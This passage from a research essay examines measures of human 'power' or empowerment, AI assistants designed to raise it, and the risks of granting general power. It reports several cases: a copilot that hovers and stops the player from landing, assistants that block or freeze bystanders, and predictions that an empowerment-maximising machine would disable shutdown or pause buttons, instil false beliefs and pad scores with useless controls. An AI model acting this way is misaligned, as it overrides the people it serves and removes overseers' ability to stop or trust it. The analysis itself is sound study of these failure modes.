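The best number of actions is then about (e^*β* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1), which is about six when *β* and *ζ* are both 2. A person with six actions chooses correctly 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power. Two actions give 0.63 bits, and twenty give only 0.65. Empowerment would rise from 1 bit for two actions to 4.3 bits for twenty.

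Heitzig and Potham tested the measure in a small simulated grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the green cell the person wanted to reach. A robot did not know which cell the person wanted. Its rewards were based on the person's power, with every open cell treated as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

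The experiment shows that a machine can find a useful sequence of actions without guessing anyone's goal. But it is a modest test of the measure, because the designers had already decided that reaching more cells was what mattered, so opening the door was bound to raise the score. The world also contained nothing like the pebbles, which could have raised the score without helping the person.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar formula from seven axioms. One is that a person's power should depend only on how attainable goals are, not on which goals are attainable. Another is that adding an unreachable goal should not change the person's power, and a third is that power over two unconnected parts of life should add up. Together, the seven axioms determine the general form of the formula but not the value of *ζ*, and they leave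 the choice of goals to the designer.

Small changes in these formulas can change what a machine does. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay makes reaching a goal worth 1% less. A machine maximising the person's immediate power would ask them to confirm an order twice under the 2025 formula but once under the 2026 one, because the later formula also counts the delay in the round of questions that succeeds.

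### The panel and the door

Suppose an injured wisher asks for as much power as possible, and the granter can supply either a panel or a door. The panel has eight buttons, and each displays a different meaningless pattern. The wisher can choose whether the door leads to a hospital or to nothing. In the comparison below, the wisher can use the device only once and never presses the wrong button.

| Measure | Panel | Door | Greater power |
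|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 8 | 2 | Panel |
| Groups of similar options, with all patterns in one group | 1 | 2 | Door |
| Essential options, if everyone would prefer the hospital | 0 | 1 | Door |
| Empowerment | 3 bits | 1 bit | Panel |
| POWER, with random scores for all outcomes | 0.89 | 0.67 | Panel |
| POWER, if only treatment matters | 0 | 1 | Door |
| Attainable goals, with every outcome as a goal | 3 bits | 1 bit | Panel |
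| Attainable goals, with "treated" and "untreated" as the goals | 0 bits | 1 bit | Door |

The panel scores higher than the door whenever the measure treats a pattern and a hospital as equally important results. Someone has to supply information about what matters before the door can score higher.

That information need not be precise. Suppose the wisher gives some of the weight in POWER to goals for which only treatment matters, and the rest to goals that assign random values to all ten outcomes. The door scores higher once the treatment goals have more than 2/11 of the weight, or about 18%. If the attainable-goals formula gives each of the ten outcomes its own weight, the door scores higher when the hospital has more than seven times the weight of any other outcome.

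Allowing for mistakes can also give the door a higher score than the panel, but for the wrong reason. With *β* = 1, *ζ* = 2 and every outcome as a goal, the attainable-goals measure gives the panel −0.68 bits and the door 0.10 bits. The panel scores lower because this person would often press the wrong one of its eight buttons. The formula still counts the patterns as worth having, and the panel would again score higher than the door if the person became more skilful.

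Describing the same situation in more detail can shift the higher empowerment score from the panel to the door. Suppose the hospital has eight wards and the wisher can choose which to enter. Counting each ward as a separate result gives the door nine results, or 3.17 bits, which is more than the panel's 3, even though the hospital is no more useful than before. Heitzig and Potham similarly decided against using single states as goals in their 2025 measure, partly because a list of such goals would work poorly as the model of the world became more detailed.

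### When empowerment fails to track goals

The panel is an invented example, and a defender of empowerment could reply that people usually care about most of the things they can control. A November 2026 paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examines how much empowerment can differ from the ability to reach goals, both in worlds designed to separate the two and in random worlds.

In one designed world, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A machine decides which controls work. If it turns on a board of seven switches, the person has eight choices at each step, because they can flip one switch or none. Empowerment over the three steps is therefore 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits, but the person cannot reach any of the four goals.

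If the machine turns on the goal controls instead, the person can reach any goal they choose with certainty. They can do so at any of the three steps or not at all, which makes thirteen possible histories and an empowerment of log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. A machine that maximised empowerment would therefore turn on the useless switches. The same happens whenever there are more switches than goals, and the gap in empowerment grows without limit as the number of switches or steps increases.

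Attainable goals do guarantee some empowerment. Suppose that no history satisfies two goals and that a person can reliably reach any of four. Anyone who sees what happened can then tell which goal the person was pursuing, and since the goal affects events only through the person's actions, empowerment must be at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this:

*B* ≤ I(goal; history) ≤ empowerment

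*B* is a minimum calculated from the person's chances of reaching each goal. The middle term, called goal revelation, is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. If a person can reach each of two goals 90% of the time, *B* is 0.53 bits. A low empowerment score can therefore show that a power is too small to serve several different goals reliably, but a high score does not show that the power serves any of them.

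Goal revelation is also a poor substitute for attainable goals. Suppose one button calls a doctor and another calls a firefighter, and each works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. An observer who doesn't know which the person wants learns 0.9 bits from seeing who arrives. If someone swaps the wires, an observer who knows about the swap still learns 0.9 bits, and empowerment stays the same. But a person who keeps following the labels never gets the help they want.

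This example depends on the person not noticing the swap. Someone who noticed could press the other button and again succeed 90% of the time. Empowerment is therefore closer to what a person could learn to do with the controls than to what they can do now. That may be good enough for a holder who has time to experiment, but not for someone who must act immediately, such as in a house fire.

Empowerment does better in the random worlds. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 of them, each with 50 possible situations, eight actions and five outcomes. On average, 85% of a situation's empowerment was goal revelation. The same situation scored best on both measures in 57.8% of the worlds. In the rest, the best situation by one measure usually scored highly on the other. The two rankings became less similar as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

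The design of these worlds favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nobody had swapped any wires. They suggest that empowerment is a reasonable guide where most controllable differences matter to people. In a large world full of pebbles, switches and display panels, many of those differences don't matter. A powerful granter told to maximise empowerment could also add more meaningless controls, since that would often be the easiest way to raise the score.

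### How much the wisher still has to specify

The wisher asked for a power in order to avoid describing their values, but every measure that ranks the door above the panel needs part of that description, namely which differences between outcomes matter and at least roughly how much. The attainable-goals formula also needs a value for *ζ*, which determines whether one certain success is worth more than several uncertain ones. The 2026 version needs a rate at which delay reduces the value of reaching a goal. These settings are value judgements, which Heitzig and Potham call normative, whereas how often people make mistakes is a question of fact.

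Counting other people's power too requires more judgements. With the suggested settings of Heitzig and Potham's 2025 formula, if one person goes from two certain options to one, no gain to a single other person who already had at least two can make up for the loss. Gains to two other people can, if each goes from two certain options to more than four. Protecting a person's last choice against gains to three others would require doubling one of the settings. A wisher could easily accept the formula without realising that it includes a decision about how to weigh one person's loss against other people's gains.

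Still, this is much less than an entire human morality. Suppose the wisher cares about twenty things, such as being healthy, having somewhere to live and keeping a friend, and an outcome can include or leave out each one. A granter choosing an outcome for the wisher might have to know how more than a million combinations compare, because the value of one thing can depend on which others come with it. A granter measuring power by attainable goals could use a list of the twenty things, perhaps with a rough weight for each. The holder of the power would decide later which to pursue and what to give up for them.

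The saving is smaller if the wisher's values are simple. If an outcome's value is just the sum of the values of the things in it, twenty weights are enough for an outcome request as well. The saving is also smaller if the granter could do harm while supplying the power, because a measure of what the wisher can achieve leaves out harms such as demolishing a neighbour's house to make room for the door.

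Asking for enough power instead of the most possible requires even fewer judgements. The wisher could ask to be able to reach each of the twenty goals, one at a time, with a probability of at least 95%. The granter would not need weights or a value for *ζ*, because it would only have to check each goal against that minimum, not decide which of two powers was greater.

The wisher would still have to write the list, and could not include goals they do not yet know they will have. Broad entries such as being able to travel, learn and stay healthy would cover many of these goals. A list of every possible outcome would cover them all, but it would bring back the problem with the pebbles.

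## Machines built to increase people's power

Some researchers have built AI assistants whose objective is to increase a person's ability to act, using empowerment or a similar measure, without working out what the person wants. This objective is a version of the request for a general power. The assistants work alongside the person and act at every step, so the experiments test what to ask a wish-granter for, but not whether asking only once is safer.

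### Helping without guessing the goal

Most work on AI assistance starts from the person's goal. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows, and the machine infers it from what the person does. The inference can fail when people act inconsistently, change their minds, or want something the designers left off the list of candidate goals.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B and opens only that one. A robot that aims to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person could not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

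The two approaches can differ even when the machine knows the person's goal. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can deliver the outcome by carrying the person to the other end, or it can clear a path, which also leaves them free to turn back or go somewhere else.

### From Asimov's laws to a simulated kitchen

In an early proposal from robotics, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing Isaac Asimov's three laws with empowerment. In Asimov's stories, the laws require robots to keep people from harm, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani objected that robots cannot apply a word like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, and that Asimov's robots find loopholes in the laws. In their proposal, the robot's empowerment would stand in for self-preservation, the person's empowerment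 for safety, and the person's influence over the robot for obedience. They did not offer this as a complete ethics for robots, and they treated it as secondary to the robot's job.

Du and colleagues built assistants and tested them in simulations. In one, four blocks surrounded a person on a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's destination. Over 100 trials with random destinations, an assistant that raised the person's empowerment always got them there, in an average of 4.8 steps. An assistant that chose between two candidate destinations, one of them correct, also succeeded every time and needed only 2.6 steps. But its success rate fell to 55% when the correct destination was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. It sometimes pushed a block onto the destination, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave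 the assistant no further clue about where they wanted to go.

In another experiment, 20 people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a marked site. A software copilot could override the player's controls but had no information about the site's location. It was trained with a reward that included a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, estimated from how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the bonus. The experiment did not test empowerment alone, because both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right site.

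When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. They blamed too much emphasis on stability. The behaviour is also consistent with how the bonus measures power. A craft in the air can reach many more positions than a landed one, so landing counts as a loss of power even when it is all the player wants to do.

Players rated their control over the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players' comments suggested that the copilot steadied the craft partly by weakening their sideways controls. The evidence that the copilot helped people land is therefore stronger than the evidence that it gave them more control.

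The methods in that study depended on simulating many possible futures, which becomes impractical in larger worlds. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to make two predictions of a later state, one using the person's latest action and one ignoring it. The more the action improved the prediction, the larger the assistant's reward. If a later state had a 50% chance given the action and a 25% chance without it, the reward would be log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Myers, Ellis and colleagues call the average of this reward over the person's actual behaviour "effective empowerment", whereas ordinary empowerment uses whichever pattern of behaviour would give the highest value.

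They also proved a connection between this measure and how well people achieve what they want. If the assistant looks far enough ahead:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β* / e) × average reward

Here *β* is how strongly the person tends to choose better actions, and the average is over the goals they might have. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. But the proof assumes a person's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, including trivial ones. It also assumes the person can eventually reach any state, which is hard to accept because people die.

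Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game about preparing meals together. The assistant's partner was a program that imitated human players, not a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 when the assistant used the method, 39 when it inferred the partner's reward, and 69 when it acted at random. The method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, where inferring the reward did about as well as acting at random. Goal inference was therefore a weak baseline in these tests.

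The researchers acknowledge that empowerment can conflict with what people want. A family with a new baby has fewer holidays to choose from, but an assistant should not try to stop people from having children. Like landing the spacecraft, having a child gives up some options to get something better.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a large block of suggested code and then have to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes Empower, a method meant to train an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer.

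The researchers take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model is given only the text before the cut and estimates how likely each following token (a word or part of a word) is. They find the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and train the assistant to suggest that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the model gives the next four tokens probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of about 91%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 36%. With a threshold of 80%, roughly the one used in the simulated tests, the assistant learns to suggest three tokens and leave the fourth to the programmer.

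The solutions in the training data came from Gemma, a language model that had attempted 4,138 programming problems. The researchers kept both its right and wrong answers. Nobody had to write solutions, rate suggestions or state a goal.

A language model also played the programmer in the simulations, which used 554 competitive programming problems. It had up to 50 rounds per problem, and in each round it could accept or reject a suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of its own. With Gemma as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the final program passed every test on 17.6% of the problems. With the best alternative assistant, which was trained to always suggest the next 20 tokens, the figure was 7.0%.

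The size of Empower's advantage depended on the models and on what it was compared with. Ellis and colleagues report an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained on fixed-length suggestions. In one pairing with a gain of about that size, that assistant reached 9.7% and Empower reached 28.2%, but the same model with no extra training reached 17.0%. In another pairing, Empower reached 21.8% and an untrained model limited to ten tokens reached 19.8%, a gap smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

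The simulated programmer sometimes accepted short suggestions more often without solving more problems. The researchers therefore also scored each correct program by the effort it took:

score = 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program that required reading 400 tokens and writing 200 would score 0.87, and an incorrect one would score zero. Empower scored higher on this measure than all the other assistants tested. However, the researchers did not report how well the simulated programmer would have done alone, so the results don't show how much any assistant increased what the programmer could do.

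Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a Llama model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
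|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

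If participants had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been only a 1.5% chance of at least 14 preferring Empower. The result for relevance could easily be due to chance. The differences in acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but participants accepted fewer Empower suggestions in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21. The study did not report whether participants solved more problems or worked faster with Empower. It shows that they liked an assistant that interrupted them less and wrote less text that they had to delete.

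The user study also used a much looser threshold than the simulated tests. The researchers chose it after a pilot, and it let the assistant learn continuations with a combined probability as low as about 6%. In the four-token example, this version would have learned to write the fourth token too. The participants therefore did not test an assistant that wrote only what was nearly certain.

### From predictable text to empowerment

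The claim that this method approximates empowerment rests on an inequality. The influence of the programmer's next token on the later text is:

I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

If the next token is easy to predict, its uncertainty H is small, so choosing it can have only a little effective empowerment. The assistant can write that token and let the programmer move on to a choice that might have more. Ellis and colleagues consider only the next choice, estimate its uncertainty from a single example, and assume that a language model can predict people well enough to be used in their place.

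The inequality implies that a predictable token has low empowerment, but an unpredictable token can have low empowerment too. Even a choice with high empowerment may not be important. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and will reappear throughout the program, so it has high empowerment, but most programmers would not mind if the assistant chose it.

A predictable choice can also matter a great deal. Suppose programs of a certain kind nearly always delete old files permanently, but this programmer wants to keep them. The assistant would suggest the line that deletes them, because that line is the likely one. The programmer can reject the suggestion only if they notice it.

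The method is also closer to guessing what people want than its description suggests, because predicting someone's next line requires some idea of what they are trying to write. Ellis and colleagues instructed their assistants to work out what code the person wanted next. Empower is distinctive because the assistant learns to stop when the guess becomes uncertain.

### When help for one person costs another

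Each of these assistants helped one person, with nobody else to consider. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander, someone in the same space whom the assistant is not trying to help. They created 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved whenever they reached it. The assistant could move the boxes, which blocked their way.

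Some assistants learned to raise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps, and others learned to infer and serve the user's goal. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over time was lower than it would have been with an assistant acting at random.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts where raising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander | Layouts where inferring the user's goal disempowered the bystander |
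|---|---|---|
| Push a box next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull a box next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The causes varied. One assistant that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap, then stood in the gap. When the bystander started in a corner behind a box, an assistant that could move any box left the box in place because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user.

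In the last case, an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so the rates include failures to help as well as active interference. The layouts also favoured conflict, because the researchers deliberately started the user where boxes could trap them. The figures show that the effect is easy to produce, but not how often it would happen in a home or an office.

The difference between 27% and 96% is the most informative result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment-raising assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's future, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. If that is right, its restraint came from a crude model of the bystander, and a more capable assistant that could foresee when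 the bystander would be in the way might lose that restraint.

As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. With the new assistant, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, while the bystander reached more. The remedy also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and someone to decide how much each person's power counts.

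### An objective for many people

An August 2026 proposal by Heitzig and Potham addresses that decision. They start from each person's power *W*, measured by the goals they could attain, and combine it across people:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξW*)

The sum runs over everyone affected, and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula favours those with little power. This form follows from requirements on the total, which must count everyone alike and rise whenever anyone gains power. The total must also rise when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their positions, and adding an all-powerful person must not change it.

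With *ξ* = 1, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power have a total of 0.68 bits, while two people with 2 bits each have a total of 1. Adding their power, as in the remedy for bystanders, would give 4 bits in both cases.

The machine must also consider the future, so the full objective combines *P* over all later steps *t*:

*L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *γ*^*t* 2^(−*ηP*))^*ρ*]

The factor *γ*, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. A larger *η* gives more weight to periods of low power, and a larger *ρ* makes the machine more averse to uncertainty. E is the average over possible outcomes.

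The machine chooses its actions at random but favors those with higher scores. The designers chose this because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, which a machine could damage by pushing the score as high as possible. If the strength of this preference is set to 5, an action that scores one bit higher is 32 times as likely.

Heitzig and Potham predict the machine's behaviour rather than testing it in experiments. They expect it to ask for confirmation and keep menus short. It would also make binding promises about its own behaviour, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually follow social norms for a similar reason. If two people gained equally from each unit of a resource, it would divide the resource equally. It would withhold the means of self-harm from someone it thought likely to use them, since injury or death would reduce that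 person's later power.

They also predict that the machine would usually disable a button that could destroy it, because pressing the button would permanently end the machine's help to people. It would often leave a pause button working, because the button gives people an extra choice. But people lose the machine's help during each pause, so the machine would disable the button if it expected them to press it too often.

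In their worked example, a person has 90 bits of power alone and 100 with the machine's help. They calculate that the machine would keep the pause button working if it expected to be paused less than about one eleventh of the time. This appears to depart from their formula, in which power is an exponent. With *ξ* and *η* both set to 1, the formula gives a limit of about one thousandth. If the machine's help were worth only 3 bits, the limit would be about 14%, so a more useful machine would accept less time paused.

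The two researchers concede that the machine might also give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would lead them to cooperate badly. It might gain more power for itself than for anyone else, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. They argue that it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because the machine would produce them only when they increased human power as the formula measures it. This defence works only if the formula measures the right thing, and they expect it to leave something out.

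The researchers propose penalising the machine when people's beliefs about each other differ from its own predictions, which would discourage deception. They also propose making it plan as though it might break down or turn against people at any time, so that people would not come to depend on it too much. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, partly because a machine could form an inaccurate but convenient picture of what people can do.

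They mention population ethics as another likely source of trouble. In the formula, each additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers *P*. With *ξ* = 1, one person with 2 bits of power gives a total of 2 bits, but two people with 2 bits each give only 1. A machine that could influence births would therefore have a reason to prevent them, unless a new person raised other people's power enough to compensate. This is another form of the problem of the family with a new baby.

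### From small worlds to a powerful granter

The designers of the grid experiments chose a world where reaching more squares was nearly always useful. The assistants could not build a board of meaningless switches to raise a person's score, or change what the person wanted. The worst they could do was block the person's way or freeze the person for three steps. A very capable granter would have many more ways to raise the score, and some could be easier than giving the person useful power. Myers and colleagues warn of a milder form of this problem, where an assistant that can restrict what it observes might improve its score without helping.

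The results do not support a simple forecast of how more capable assistants will affect bystanders. When assistants raised the user's empowerment, those that could move any box disempowered bystanders less often than those that had to stand next to one. When assistants inferred the user's goal, the most capable ones disempowered bystanders in nearly every layout. Tests of only the two weakest kinds of assistant would have shown little difference between the objectives.

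The coding experiments are closer to ordinary life, but the programmer could see every suggestion and reject it. Small, reversible steps like these make a tool safer than a command power, and they would protect the programmer whatever objective the assistant had. The user study is therefore good evidence that people like an assistant that leaves decisions to them, but weak evidence about a granter that acts without approval, especially since all the problems came from competitive programming or resembled short exercises.

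The grids also omit most of what goes on in people's minds. *Who's in Charge? (2026)*, a study of real conversations with AI assistants, treats people as disempowered when they act from distorted beliefs or from values that are not authentically their own. Over time, this can lead them into situations that don't fit what they truly value, perhaps without their noticing. The researchers could mostly measure only the potential for disempowerment, because conversations rarely reveal a person's authentic values.

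A count of reachable squares would not register such a loss, because someone with false beliefs can still walk to as many places as before. The objective for many people can register it, because false beliefs can lower a person's chance of reaching a goal. But that objective uses a fixed list of possible goals, so it would not detect a machine that changed which of those goals a person pursued.

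## What the holder of the power may do with it

If the granter gets everything right, the power does what the holder tells it to, leaves their mind alone and stops on request. Any remaining danger comes from the holder.

### Deciding what to do first

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson accused Yudkowsky of trying to take over the world with a rapidly self-improving AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking what Hanson would do with unlimited power, if someone gave it to him, so as not to take over the world. He specified that the power would work with perfect precision and have no side effects, so that Hanson could not answer with practical excuses.

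Yudkowsky doesn't accept that doing nothing with the power is neutral. A holder who could cure every illness and chooses not to has decided that sick people will stay sick. He grants that someone who fears destroying the world would be right to leave the power alone, though he thinks there are better things to do with it. When Hanson suggested taking advice, Yudkowsky called that an evasion too, and asked what advice Hanson would give himself.

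Unlimited power also takes away excuses that everyone else relies on. A lawmaker can say that a law protecting everybody's freedom must also protect a deranged man who spends all day giving himself electric shocks. The holder of unlimited power could protect everybody's freedom except that man's, and so must decide whether to.

Yudkowsky once made a similar mistake when he thought he should become as intelligent as possible as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realised that he could keep enlarging his mind for ever, so wanting more intelligence did not settle what it was for. Someone who wants to create a quadrillion happy people has the same problem, because they could as easily create a quintillion.

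One advantage claimed for requesting a power is that the wisher need not state future goals. But somebody still has to think about those goals before acting on them, and ordinary obstacles force people to do so. Someone who wants to divert a river must raise money, hire engineers and listen to the people downstream. A holder of the power could divert it within hours without taking any of these steps.

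The holder could argue that they don't have to use all of the power right away. They could begin with uses that hardly anyone disputes, such as curing a patient who asks to be cured, and put off the rest. This is a good argument, but the greater the power, the more harm waiting does. About sixty million people die each year, so that many would die while a holder who could have saved them spent a year thinking.

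### Powers that come too early

Yudkowsky argued in an essay published on Christmas Day 2008 that some options harm the person who receives them. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, reprints a summary of the essay's main worry, a world where one failure of resolve in a lifetime can leave someone permanently addicted or with a badly edited brain.

The essay begins with John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, whose hero, Phaethon, is about to come of age and take command of a superintelligent machine. The machine will carry out almost anything he asks, including surgery on his own mind. His father warns him that an adult can destroy their own judgement in one rash moment, and that nobody may then force a cure on them.

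A holder with power over their own mind can, like Phaethon, make a mistake they cannot correct. If they drop a beam, they can lift it again, but if they remove their own capacity for regret, they will see nothing to put right. Even if the chance of such a mistake is only one in a thousand each year, the chance of making it at least once in a thousand years is about 63%.

Yudkowsky would prefer people to gain dangerous abilities only through their own efforts. Anyone who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centres would have to learn the neuroscience and build the instruments, and he hopes that by then they would know better. For the most dangerous abilities, he suggests, people might even have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, without textbooks. He says this is different from forbidding people to use powers they have grown into. He objects most to handing someone a dangerous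 power as "an untimely gift", which is what a genie does when it grants a general power.

This remedy assumes that skill and good sense grow together, which they often don't. An anaesthetist, for example, can become addicted to an opioid despite knowing exactly what it does.

Delay may be a better safeguard. Suppose the holder is in a reckless mood on one day in a hundred, and a change to their own mind takes effect only if they request it on three days, a month apart. If their moods on those days were independent, the chance of being reckless on all three would be one in a million. A depression lasting months would defeat this rule, so the holder might also require a friend's agreement. They would have to set up these safeguards before the first bad day, and the power would have to let them restrict their own later use of it.

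Yudkowsky also suggests why people feel safer with a power than they are. He knows someone who drives across the country because he is afraid of flying, although flying the same distance is much safer. Some people, he says, cannot bear to give up the steering wheel. In the same way, someone who imagines a future full of terrible options can tell themselves they would never choose those options. Yudkowsky thinks people overrate their own choices, and he would accept a benevolent superintelligence that did not offer some options.

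That is a reason to let a faithful granter decide, if the wisher can find one. But someone who has just found a lamp can't check how the genie has granted past wishes, the way a traveller can check an airline's safety record. They may reasonably prefer to ask for the power and decide for themselves how to use it.

### Advice that is always right

Dependence is a slower danger, and the holder may never notice it. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, describes the Whispering Earring, which advises whoever wears it. Its advice is always better than anything the wearer would have thought of, though not always the best possible, and it aims at whatever will make the wearer happiest. The earring first whispers, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, it never repeats the suggestion.

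At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it recommends what to have for breakfast. In the end it uses a language of hisses and clicks to tell the wearer how far to contract each muscle, and obeying becomes a reflex. A book records the lives of 274 wearers, who usually became rich and much loved, and none of them regretted taking the advice. But the priests who prepared their bodies for burial noticed that the neocortex, which people use for reasoning, had wasted away, while the parts of the brain that handle reflexes had grown. A visitor named Kadmi Rachumion questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

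The earring grants knowledge and serves the wearer's own happiness rather than some other goal. But the argument's fourth premise, that the holder chooses the means and corrects mistakes, fails here, because after enough years of good advice the wearer does neither. The wearers' lack of regret is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, since regret requires some of the judgement they had lost.

One reader said she might not care who was living the life, as long as it was happy and successful. Scott Alexander asked her whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and then lived much the same life, only better. Anyone who wants to live their own life will refuse, but the comparison is less persuasive to someone who cares only about how the life goes.

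Another reader pointed out that many goals include doing the thinking oneself. Someone who wants to solve a sudoku doesn't want to be told where the numbers go. Good advice for that goal would leave most of the puzzle for them to solve, so a power that served all of a person's goals, not only their happiness, might never weaken their judgement. The wisher would have to know in advance to ask for such a power, which adds another requirement to the wish.

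A third reader proposed a rule for using the earring safely. He would wear it for a day or two each week, and if it ever told him to do something he could see no plausible reason for, he would take it off for a month. This would keep his judgement in practice, but he would lose the most valuable advice, since an adviser far wiser than he is would often recommend things whose reasons he could not see.

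His rule works for an earring because the wearer can tell when it is speaking. The hardest case came from a fourth reader, who imagined a pair of glasses that make good choices look attractive. To the wearer, swindlers look dishonest and salad tastes amazing. A dial controls the strength of the effect, and at a low setting the glasses only make the wearer's worst temptations less appealing. The wearer makes every choice, including where to set the dial, but may still come to depend on the glasses completely. If the power isn't keeping them alive, a holder could guard against this by going without it for a week now and then to see how well they manage.

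### A power that serves any goal

A wish for the ability to achieve "my goals, whatever they turn out to be" deliberately leaves the goals unspecified, so it gives no protection to the people those goals might hurt. If Mr White's neighbours had heard him wish for two hundred pounds, they could have decided whether they minded, but they could not have judged a wish for the means to do whatever he wanted next year.

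One commenter on Yudkowsky's question argued that any use of unlimited power would make enemies. Giving every individual what they want would destroy traditions and collective ways of life that other people value, and imposing one utopia would anger everyone who wanted a different one. Another commenter proposed altering everyone's mind so that they approved. Others replied that this would be a more complete conquest than anyone has ever achieved, and that the fair test was what people would say if they heard the plan beforehand. That is a good test, but nobody could make a holder with unlimited power apply it.

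In January 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith warned about the wish to become godlike. He partly shares the view that nature and raw intelligence cannot be trusted to care about what people value, but he says this view easily leads to wanting to control everything oneself. His main example is Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which argues that competition rewards whoever sacrifices other values for power, and that the only escape is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the whole universe. Alexander admits that central control risks another Stalin, but Carlsmith observes that he seems willing to take that risk.

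Carlsmith explains why the usual warnings stop persuading people who think this way. Planned economies failed partly because the planners knew too little, but a godlike planner would know a great deal. Someone might ordinarily step aside for Lincoln because Lincoln is wiser. If both could make themselves as wise as they liked, they would differ only in their values, and people tend to trust their own.

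Against this, he points to what people have learned from tyranny, and to the traditions of individual rights and checks and balances that grew partly out of those lessons. People remain suspicious of anyone who seeks power, even someone who claims to want it to do good, and he thinks this suspicion deserves some credit. He also notes that people who fear an AI because it would want to rule the universe sometimes want much the same thing for themselves, or for someone who shares their values.

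People also need power to cure diseases and defeat the Nazis, so his warning is not against power in general. He distinguishes someone who would accept power if it came without ethical problems from someone who is trying to become a dictator. The wisher is somewhere between the two, because they push nobody aside to get the power but do ask for it. The genie's gift also bypasses the elections, rivals and expense that normally give other people a chance to object.

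### Whether power makes people more selfish

Carlsmith's suspicion would matter less if decent people stayed decent when they gained power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested whether they do, using real money. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly chose 162 as leaders. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points, which reduced the followers' total by 60.

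The researchers varied power by giving some leaders three followers instead of one, and some a fourth option, which gave the leader an extra 150 points and took 180 from the followers. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, repeated the design at another European university and analysed 149 leaders. The table shows the share of leaders who took one of the selfish options. The first results column comes from a statistical model and the second from a simple count.

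| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
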